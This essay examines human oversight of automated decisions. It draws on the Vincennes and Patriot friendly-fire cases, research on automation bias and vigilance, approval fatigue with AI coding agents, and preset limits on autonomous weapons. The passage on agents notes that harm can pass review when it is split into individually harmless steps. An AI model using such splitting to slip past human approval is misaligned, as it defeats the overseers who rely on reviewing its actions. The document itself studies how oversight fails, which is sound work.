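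The label on the track also put the burden of proof on the airliner. According to a less heavily censored copy of Fogarty's report, crews identified "all" tracks from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy" under regional instructions. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, called for a change to those instructions in an endorsement attached to the report. The operator who applied the label was following a rule, so Rogers could learn nothing from the label about this particular aircraft. The crew then sent radio warnings and treated the lack of an answer as a bad sign. Fogarty concluded that the pilot, busy with take-off and two air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the emergency frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

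Senior officers disagreed about whether better information would have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude report had determined the decision to fire, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield and not responding to warnings. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data, and called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile.

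If, as Crowe argued, a climbing aircraft with a civilian code would still have looked hostile enough to shoot, then almost nothing the crew could have learned in the time available would have led Rogers to refuse. Crowe said in the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* that the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft was harmless. If the procedure is to fire unless such evidence appears, the person approving the shot has very little to decide.

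Rogers had the authority to refuse, and nothing in the inquiry suggests that anyone would have punished him for doing so. But he was under pressure to fire, because his orders made defending the ship his first duty and, according to Fogarty, the attack on the Stark was among the things on his mind. A captain who wrongly holds fire may lose his ship. After the Vincennes wrongly fired, Fogarty recommended no discipline for anybody, and the defense secretary withdrew a private letter of censure that Crist had issued to the adviser. There are good reasons to protect people who make honest mistakes in combat, but later captains could see that the Navy found it easier to forgive wrongly firing than wrongly holding fire.

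The first public account repeated the crew's errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe announced that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the normal air corridor. The aircraft was actually climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

### Did the crew fail, or the system?

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes to show that people can fail even when a system works. In their account, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing after take-off, but the crew reported it as a descending military aircraft.

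Aegis recorded a climb and a Mode III code, both of which fitted an airliner, but it did not label the track civilian. One operator labelled it an assumed enemy, and another later tagged it as an F-14. Crowe noted in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and the radar operators could not judge a contact's size. The code proved little by itself, since any aircraft can send in Mode III. The crew ignored data that should have raised serious doubt, but it is wrong, or at least too strong, to say that they overruled a computer that had classified the track as an airliner.

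*Machine Failing*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, traces the accident to the design of the software. The large screens that Rogers and his advisers watched could not show altitude in real time. The smaller consoles gave the current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so a sailor had to remember an earlier reading and compare the two. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier systems. He argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing. RCA wrote the specification, and the Navy's reviewers came back for one meeting of a few hours, which Jaffe considered a poor way to design a display.

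The tests would not easily have exposed the problem. Congress's auditors, who had finished their interviews months before the shootdown, found that crews in Aegis trials could often predict the direction, timing and type of the next threat. When crews knew that a hostile target was about to appear, they got no practice at deciding whether a target was hostile.

The article also describes a possible mix-up of track numbers. The airliner's number changed from 4474 to 4131, and Aegis may have given the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. A sailor asking about 4474 would then have heard about an aircraft that was descending. Fogarty ruled out a different fault, in which two aircraft shared the number 4131. His timeline shows that someone on the Vincennes called up 4474 at 10:22 and got an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the airliner's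 speed as 445 knots, but the tapes show about 385. The similar speeds hint at a mix-up, but the distant aircraft was at 11,900 feet, and nothing shows that the sailor who reported the descent was looking at it.

The two readings are compatible. Anyone who checked the right readout would have seen an altitude of 12,000 feet, which contradicted the report of 7,800. The adviser's failure to look was a human error, but the design made it easy to pass along the wrong altitude and left a busy person to search for the right one. Fogarty found that Aegis had functioned as designed, but recommended putting altitude on the large screens and finding a way to make the IFF readout follow the selected track. Crowe also wanted the screen to show the words "ascending" or "descending". These sensible recommendations suggest that the crew was not solely at fault.

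### Automation bias

The Vincennes is not a simple case of people trusting a machine too much. Kahn and colleagues divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction or recommendation from the system. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. An analyst makes the first kind of error when she blocks an honest customer because the score is high. She makes the second when a colleague mentions a suspicious payment and she ignores it because the software did not flag it.

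The Vincennes shootdown has been classed as a case of bias against automation. That fits the error about the aircraft's altitude, where the crew believed each other over the recorded data. It fits the error about the identification code less well, because a sailor believed a readout that was picking up the wrong aircraft. Telling operators to be more sceptical of automation, or less, would have helped with only one of these errors.

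More time to check a system's output doesn't prevent errors of commission if people see no reason to check. The British Post Office prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches after a faulty accounting system showed money missing. Managers and investigators had months to consider each case, but they preferred to believe that hundreds of people had turned to theft rather than that the software was wrong. Patriot crews made the same kind of error in 2003, when they had only seconds to decide.

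Experiments suggest that the risk of relying too much on an AI depends partly on how much a person knows about AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a test with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after seeing a recommendation that they were told came from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Harder tasks and assurances that the aid was well tested also made a difference. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no aircraft at stake, so the pattern across levels of knowledge is more useful than the size of the effects.

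Training does not seem to cure automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases, along with advice from a chatbot, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. That group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the group given sound advice. The trial was small, but its participants were professionals who knew that such systems make mistakes.

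*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether a person and an AI do better together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. Combining the two helped where people were better than the AI, and tended to make results worse where the AI was better.

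This result counts against requiring human approval everywhere. Suppose a system is right in 95 cases out of 100, and a reviewer corrects three of its five errors but overturns seven right answers. Together they are right in only 91. But this score counts all errors equally. If the three corrected errors were shots at airliners, and the seven new ones were failures to fire at drones that a second layer of defence could still stop, the reviewer would be well worth having. The comparison in an earlier section accounts for how much harm each kind of error does, which an average over experiments cannot do.

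### Approval fatigue

The problem also arises in ordinary office work with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. A programming agent may ask for approval before it edits a file, runs a command or connects to a website. A careful user reads the first few requests, but by the fortieth the user wants the job finished and has learned that the answer is nearly always yes, so may approve the request without reading it.

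Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its programming agent approve 93% of permission requests. A high approval rate is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove carelessness, because it is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests should have been refused. If 20 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of all requests. A reviewer who refuses 20 at random also approves 98%, but would be expected to catch fewer than one of the harmful requests.

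A user who approves steps one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. An agent might ask to copy a customer list into a folder and, half an hour later, to publish the folder on a website. Each request looks harmless on its own, so the user would have to remember the first while reading the second, with perhaps thirty others in between. Sailors on the Vincennes similarly had to remember an earlier altitude to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

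### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the system's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Bučinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others, one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion and one that made them click to see it. The 199 participants were choosing ingredients for healthier meals. The designs reduced how often people followed bad suggestions, compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but did not end the problem. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard. The method also takes seconds that a ship's crew may not have when a missile is approaching at 900 metres a second, so it is better suited to decisions like the bank's account closures.

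Planting false cases addresses a different problem, that people tend to miss things they rarely find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback kept people alert afterwards. The practice also leads to more false alarms, because it primes people to find targets.

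An organization can also use planted cases to estimate *c*, the chance that a person notices a wrong action. If a bank inserts 40 false fraud alerts among the real ones and the analyst approves 30, the bank can estimate her *c* at about a quarter. Four planted cases would be too few for a useful estimate. The bank would also need to be certain that approving a fake alert could not block a real customer. Fogarty similarly recommended that some of the target drones in the Navy's live missile exercises fly like airliners and send civilian codes. A crew that fired at one would destroy only a drone and could learn from the mistake.

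Asking for approval less often may be the most practical remedy for agents. Anthropic (2025) reported in *Beyond permission prompts* that confining its agent to approved files and websites cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. A job that used to produce 50 requests would then produce eight, and reading them at ten seconds each would take 80 seconds instead of more than eight minutes. However, nobody reviews what the agent does inside those limits, so whoever sets them has to get them right.

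The evidence for adding a second reviewer is disappointing. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared individuals with two-person crews in a flight simulation. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation had not flagged (errors of omission) and to follow the automation when other instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). Two people looking at the same screen may each assume that the other has checked it. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission.

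A second person seems likely to be more useful if they have different evidence and a separate duty to look at it. The Vincennes once had something close to this. Before entering the Gulf, Rogers moved his best air-warfare officer into the seat beside him as adviser, and on July 3 a less experienced officer was air-warfare coordinator. Crist thought this removed a double check on the reports reaching the captain. The adviser was also handling radio reports to headquarters, a job Fogarty said he should not have had. Crowe proposed that the adviser or the coordinator should confirm any important report that arrives just before firing. Rogers had little time, but enough for this check, since reading one number off a console takes a second or two.

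### Signs of a rubber stamp

An organisation can look for an empty approval before it causes an accident. The following signs are worth checking:

- Reviewers approve cases faster than they could read them.
- They approve planted errors about as often as sound proposals.
- They see only the recommendation and the evidence the system chose to support it.
- Approving takes one click, while refusing takes a form, a reason or a manager's consent.
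- Managers track delays and refusals but never look for wrong approvals.
- Several people sign, but all of them rely on the same report.
- Missing information counts in favour of going ahead.
- A colleague who objects has no way to make anyone stop and check.

The Vincennes had the last three: a trained crew, a captain who had already refused once, and accurate data on the ship's consoles.

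## Supervising a system that acts unless stopped

A system that acts unless stopped keeps acting while its supervisor is distracted, even when it is making a mistake. The supervisor has to notice each error and stop it before the veto window closes.

### The steps of a veto

To veto an action, a supervisor has to notice what the system is about to do, understand that it is wrong, decide to stop it, and then do so.

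Suppose, with invented numbers, that a friendly fighter with a broken transponder is returning to a warship whose computer can fire by itself. The computer displays the planned engagement and launches an interceptor 10 seconds later. The interceptor takes 12 seconds to reach the fighter, and the operator must send any abort command at least 2 seconds before it gets there. The operator therefore has a veto window of 10 + 12 − 2 = 20 seconds.

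| Step | What the supervisor does | Alert | After a quiet hour | Alert and rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees the planned engagement | 4 s | 9 s | 4 s |
| Understand | Compares the track with friendly flight plans | 9 s | 11 s | 6 s |
| Decide | Weighs the danger to the ship against the danger to a pilot | 4 s | 4 s | 2 s |
| Act | Finds and presses the abort control | 2 s | 2 s | 1 s |
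| Total | | 19 s | 26 s | 13 s |

The alert supervisor saves the fighter with one second to spare, and the rehearsed supervisor saves it with seven. Both act after the launch, so each wastes a missile. The supervisor who has spent an hour watching an empty screen acts six seconds too late to save the fighter.

The alert supervisor takes 19 seconds on average, but many vetoes will arrive late if individual times often vary by two or three seconds. The supervisor can also fail at a step for reasons other than time. A supervisor who gets each of the four steps right 90% of the time completes all four only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time, so about a third of the errors get through.

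The system's plan may also change while the supervisor is studying it. Larwood and colleagues model the person and the machine as two cycles of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, which may run at very different speeds. They list recommendations that change too often as one failure. If the computer revises its plan every five seconds and the supervisor needs nine to understand it, the supervisor is always judging an old plan.

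### Why watching is hard

Most of the time, supervisors have nothing to stop. Mackworth (1948), in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, tested how well people keep watch in such conditions. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. These jumps came many times an hour and were easy to recognise, whereas a wrong engagement may come once in a sailor's career and look much like a right one.

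The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better machines do not solve this problem. Designers automate a task because they believe a machine will do it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine. They also leave the operator the parts of the task they could not work out how to automate. The operator's skills fade with less practice, but a breakdown may demand more skill than normal running. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which needs a person least often, may require the most spending on operator training.

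She also saw that training can't enable a person to check each of a computer's decisions as it happens if the computer decides faster than the person or weighs more factors. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the same difficulty in an email about Patriot crews, asking how to keep them vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect crews to sustain that vigilance. He adds that automation can leave operators with less to do but more to watch, because a complex system has more components to monitor.

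### Taking back control

People who have been watching a machine do a task are often slow or clumsy when they have to take over. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied it with a simulated car-navigation task. Some volunteers chose routes without help, and some received suggestions from a computer. For others, the computer chose the route; some of them could approve it, some could veto it and some had no say. The computer then failed, and everyone had to choose alone.

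Volunteers who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They had taken in the individual facts about as well but understood their meaning less well. Leaving people more control reduced the loss. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to switching from actively working out a route to passively following one.

This supports giving supervisors part of the work, such as identifying some tracks by hand. The effect could be larger on a ship, because it is harder to notice that a computer is giving bad advice than that it has stopped giving advice.

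Automated driving provides the most measurements of how long people take to regain control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.5 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and about six seconds for drivers who were reading. The slowest took more than 20 seconds. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average time of roughly three seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a phone or tablet.

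Those times measure how soon drivers take the controls, and driving well again takes longer. In *Transition to manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after the car handed over. If a carmaker allows ten seconds for a takeover, drivers may therefore have their hands on the wheel in time but not yet be driving well. Weaver and DeLucia (2022) pooled 51 experiments in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* and found that the displays tested so far, which gave drivers extra information, had no effect on how well they took over.

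Professional training doesn't remove the problem either. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 was over the Atlantic when its airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot disconnected. According to Breaking Defense, the junior pilot kept pulling back on the stick. The automation would have overridden this dangerous command in normal flight, but it did not in the emergency mode, which the pilots knew only from simulators. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people aboard.

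### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the Patriot battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

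According to a copy of the inquiry's findings on a pilots' forum, *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the Patriot computer's criteria for recognising these missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent towards the base. The inquiry thought the Army should have used tighter criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found the rules of engagement too weak to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft in self-defence.

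The jet's IFF equipment should have prevented the mistake. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure, although the equipment seemed normal to the aircrew. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported the American investigation's conclusion that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. A supervisor would have had to go beyond those procedures to stop the shot.

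The British inquiry put the time available to the crew at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. Each veto in the table needs more than ten seconds but no more than a minute. Even a minute would have been of limited use, because the crew had little information beyond the computer's classification.

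The accounts also differ on which mode the Patriot batteries were in. Breaking Defense reports that they were in automatic mode, firing unless a person overrode them. But Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. FlightGlobal's statement that the battery was in "autonomous mode" doesn't settle this, because the term refers to the battery's missing communications equipment.

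Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that destroyed the battery's equipment. Nobody was hurt. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any launch. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

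On April 2, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley, radar interference caused the false track. A tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. The computers were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. If Hawley is right, the crew may never have known they were firing at an aircraft.

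The 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report cited by Brookings describes an operator approving the system's recommendation to fire. This is consistent with Hawley's account if "approving" refers to the director's order, but the two may simply conflict. In both accounts, the way the system was actually controlled differed from its nominal mode. In Hawley's, a precaution meant to put a person in the loop left the computer to fire, while in the report's, a person was formally in the loop but did not check anything.

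An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. To use that last chance to stop the missile, the director would have had to realise within seconds that the launch was unintended or that the track was false.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. On the shootdowns, the board found three main shortfalls:

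- The military's Mode IV IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
- Patriot, Aegis and other air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic procedures, displays and software were a poor match for conditions in Iraq.

The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare errors could be fatal. It recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control.

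### Training and software

Hawley blames the shootdowns largely on how the Army adopted automation. Patriot's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost any incoming object would be hostile. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Operators also had few opportunities to influence an engagement in automatic mode. In 1992, Hawley warned the Army about using this mode, but Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had made commanders confident.

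After that war, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied". The Army's own inquiry criticised training that emphasised rote drills over judgment, and a crew could pass every drill without ever having to decide that the computer was wrong.

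Hawley describes the result as a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation. The system still needs a human operator in unusual situations, but routine operation does little to prepare the operator for them. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on software development. The Army and Raytheon, the main contractor, fixed Patriot's requirements early and left most feedback from operators until the end, when changes were expensive. Tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the developers did not correct the fault and operators' training did not cover it. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have reduced the risk much, because they would have had little time or information with which to override the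 computer.

Hawley and Ding differ partly in emphasis, since Hawley also criticises this way of developing weapons. Ding's argument is stronger in the Tornado case. Training could not have repaired the aircraft's IFF equipment or narrowed the computer's criteria, although a crew who knew about the fault might have hesitated. Training matters more in the F/A-18 case as Hawley tells it, because a director who remembered the automatic mode would have given a different order. But with a better design, a command that sounded like preparation would not have launched a missile.

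Later tests suggest that neither problem was easy to fix. Hawley reports that when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still too frequent. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so the test could not show clearly how much the new software had helped.

### The Army and the Navy compared

The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot can both fire by themselves, but Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army favoured the system's decisions while the Navy favoured people's. They cite Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy gives sailors more of the work of identifying tracks, and its captains can keep Auto-Special, the mode in which Aegis fires unless stopped, switched off for months.

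Their comparison shows that the technology does not dictate how an organisation uses it, but not which approach is safer. The two systems have three well-known fatal shootdowns of the wrong aircraft between them, one by the Navy and two by the Army. That is the most even split possible for three accidents, so it is consistent with the services being equally safe. Adding the USS Gettysburg's non-fatal shootdown of an American fighter in 2024 makes it two each. The Navy's shootdowns killed far more people, 290 compared with the Army's three.

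A fair comparison would also have to account for how many friendly aircraft each system tracked and how long it was free to fire. The services differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the mode. Patriot's fire-control van held two people, while an Aegis watch has ten or twelve. After 2003 the Army tested a larger command post, which Hawley compares to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. If friendly-fire incidents had then become less common, the extra people might have been the reason, regardless of the mode.

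The Army could get better evidence from simulations by giving similar crews the same raids, assigning the mode at random, and counting the friendly aircraft they hit and the missiles they miss. Exercises produce enough errors to compare the modes, although simulated raids cannot reproduce the fear of a real one.

### Supervision in practice

A common estimate in robotics is that one person can look after about N/I + 1 machines, where N is the time a machine can run unattended and I is the time it then needs from a person. If each machine can run for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can look after ten.

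This estimate assumes that alerts never overlap. Suppose one person supervises ten AI agents, each of which raises an alert at random about once an hour. Each alert takes two minutes to judge, so the supervisor is busy for an average of 20 minutes an hour. But while she is judging one alert, the chance that at least one of the other nine agents raises another is 1 − e^(−9 × 2/60), or about 26%. If the veto window is also two minutes, the second alert will expire before she finishes judging it. Her employer should therefore plan staffing around overlapping alerts as well as the average workload.

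**Alarms.** A good alarm shortens the first step of a veto. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a visual warning alone. But too many alarms lengthen the second step. The pilots of Flight 447 received so many warnings that they struggled to work out what was happening. People also learn to ignore alarms. In 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and other checks on drivers using its Autosteer feature. Four months later, regulators opened a new investigation into the feature and the update. An alarm that specifies what the system will do, to which track and in how many seconds gives the supervisor more information to act on than a flashing light.

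The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". A crew that knows an exercise will contain a false track gets less practice at noticing one unprompted, which is half the work of a veto. Instructors should time crews from when the track first appears on the display to when they abort the shot, and compare the slowest attempts with the time available for a veto. Crews can also make some decisions in advance, such as aborting any shot at a track inside a friendly return corridor unless a second sensor confirms a missile. Hawley warns that simulators rarely reproduce the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene.

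**The safe state after a stop.** Designers have to decide what a system does after someone stops it. If the bank's analyst switches off the fraud software, the bank could let every payment through or hold them all, and neither is harmless. An air-defence weapon has no completely safe state, because it cannot stop a missile if it cannot fire. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific approval before firing, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft but would often have been too slow against further ballistic missiles, though none came. A narrower stop, which cancels one engagement or closes one sector, would give up less protection. Restarting should take a separate command that makes clear whether anything will fire immediately.

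**Handover between modes.** In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. According to Ding, the captain had put the navigation system into a backup mode that let crew at different stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. A handover therefore needs one person to give up control and another to confirm taking it, and both need to be able to see the current mode.

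The person taking over also needs time to understand what is happening. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A ship's crew could similarly identify tracks by hand for several minutes before leaving automatic mode, if the threat allows.

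## Setting limits for a system that acts without supervision

Once an armed drone loses its radio link, nobody can veto its next attack. Any human judgment about that attack has to come before launch, when a commander decides where the drone may search, for how long, what it may attack and how often. These restrictions, called *preset limits*, have to take the place of an operator's approval or veto.

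In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written for the think tank CNAS, former US deputy defense secretary Robert Work argues that a weapon may finish an attack alone if the attack follows directly from a person's deliberate and lawful decision. He gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 small warheads over a group of armoured vehicles. Each warhead selects a vehicle within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators. A commander who could not use such a weapon might drop less accurate bombs instead.

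Work's argument is strong for a weapon that acts within seconds, because what the commander knew at launch is still nearly up to date. The argument weakens the longer a weapon searches, since people and vehicles keep moving.

### The kinds of limit

The table shows how the main kinds of limit would apply to an imaginary drone that hunts missile launchers and to the bank's fraud software when it blocks payments without supervision.

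| Limit | The drone | The fraud software | How harm can still occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Searches one marked box | Blocks only online payments | A civilian truck drives into the box |
| Duration | Searches for 20 minutes | Runs alone only overnight | The situation changes in the first five minutes |
| Target class | Attacks only objects that match its target library | Blocks payments but never closes accounts | A harmless object resembles a target |
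| Number or value | Carries one warhead | Blocks at most 300 payments an hour | The first action is the wrong one |
| Required confidence | Attacks only above a 95% match | Blocks only above a set score | The software is confident and wrong |
| Automatic shutdown | Disarms if its sensors disagree | Stops if blocks reach three times the usual rate | The fault does not affect the quantity measured |
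| Lost communications | Flies home, or carries on | Holds the payment, or lets it through | The fallback is the wrong one for the situation |

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of harmless objects a system encounters. LOCAAS, an American drone developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers, could search a box of 62 square miles and attack whatever matched its target library. As an invented example, suppose the box contains 80 trucks and no launcher, and the software mistakes one truck in 100 for a launcher. The chance that the drone attacks a truck is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. In a box half the size, with 40 trucks, the chance is about 33%. A longer search raises the chance as more trucks drive in.

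LOCAAS passed its tests, but according to CNAS, Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they judged the risk of a mistaken attack too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions. A data link would have let an operator check each target, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

The area a weapon searches can also grow with time. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s flew to an enemy ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. After half an hour, a ship moving at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its starting point, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the circle is four times as large.

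A limit on target class works best where few other objects could fit the description. CAPTOR, an American mine fielded in 1979, sat anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew which areas to avoid. The choice of location therefore greatly reduced how much the mine's sensors had to distinguish.

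A limit on the number of attacks is useful because it caps the damage even if the software gets every decision wrong. A drone with one warhead can destroy at most one truck by mistake. But launching 50 of these drones raises the cap to 50 trucks, so the limit needs to cover the whole group.

A minimum confidence score is a weak limit on its own, because the score comes from the same software it is meant to limit. Raising the minimum reduces wrong attacks on familiar kinds of object, but also makes the system miss more real targets. For an unfamiliar object, the score may be high but unreliable.

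The rule a system follows when it loses communications can change its control mode. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls jammed communications the strongest military case for autonomy, since a drone that depends on its link is useless without it, but also points out that jamming removes the human safeguard. If a supervised drone keeps operating on its own after losing contact, an enemy with a jammer can decide when it becomes unsupervised. A commander who would accept a wide search area with an operator watching should set a narrower one for when the link fails.

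ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defence. No one can make that decision while a drone is out of contact, so an attack mission flown without contact would always need a waiver. The commander would then have to rely on the other limits.

### Harpy, Kargu-2 and V2U

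Israel's Harpy has been able to detect and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area and then dives onto a target. The main limit on it is the type of target. Few civilian objects emit the signals of an air-defence radar, so restricting the Harpy to a list of those signals excludes almost everything else on the ground. But the drone cannot tell from a signal what is next to the radar, and an enemy could park one beside a hospital. The commander has to address that risk through the limits on area and time, using information gathered before launch.

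The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, has a harder task because its makers designed it to attack people. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that during the 2020 fighting, forces allied to the government in Tripoli hunted down convoys and retreating fighters with remotely operated drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel said operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link.

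The panel did not say that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone, although news reports treated this as possibly the first time one had. Its use of "or" leaves open which weapon made any given attack, and the "significant casualties" in its next paragraph are losses of air-defence systems.

Turkish sources deny that the drone chose its own targets. EurAsian Times reported that the chief executive of STM, the state-owned manufacturer, said an operator has to press a button. Gürcan (2021) cites Turkish military sources who confirmed that the Kargu-2 had been used in Libya several times, but said it operated autonomously only on the way to the target area. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official Ismail Demir denied an autonomous attack but conceded that Turkey could field the capability. All these sources had an interest in denying the UN report. The two sides mostly agree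 about what the drone can do, but disagree about what its operators let it do.

Outside evidence may never settle the matter. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that an autonomous drone looks like any other from the ground. Even taking one apart does not always show what it can do.

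In Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu considers whether preset limits could make such a drone lawful. He thinks commanders could largely avoid having to tell civilians from fighters by using it only where they expect no civilians and have taken precautions to keep them away. However, the law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight, and they are usually in the same places as soldiers still fighting, so limiting the area will not exclude them. A drone might recognise a dropped weapon as surrender, but an injured soldier may be unable to drop his. This matters for Libya because the panel described attacks on retreating forces.

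Ukrainian military intelligence claims that Russia's V2U drone, first known to have been used in combat in February 2025, can search for and select targets by itself, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, partly because intercepted V2Us lacked the components an operator would need to control them.

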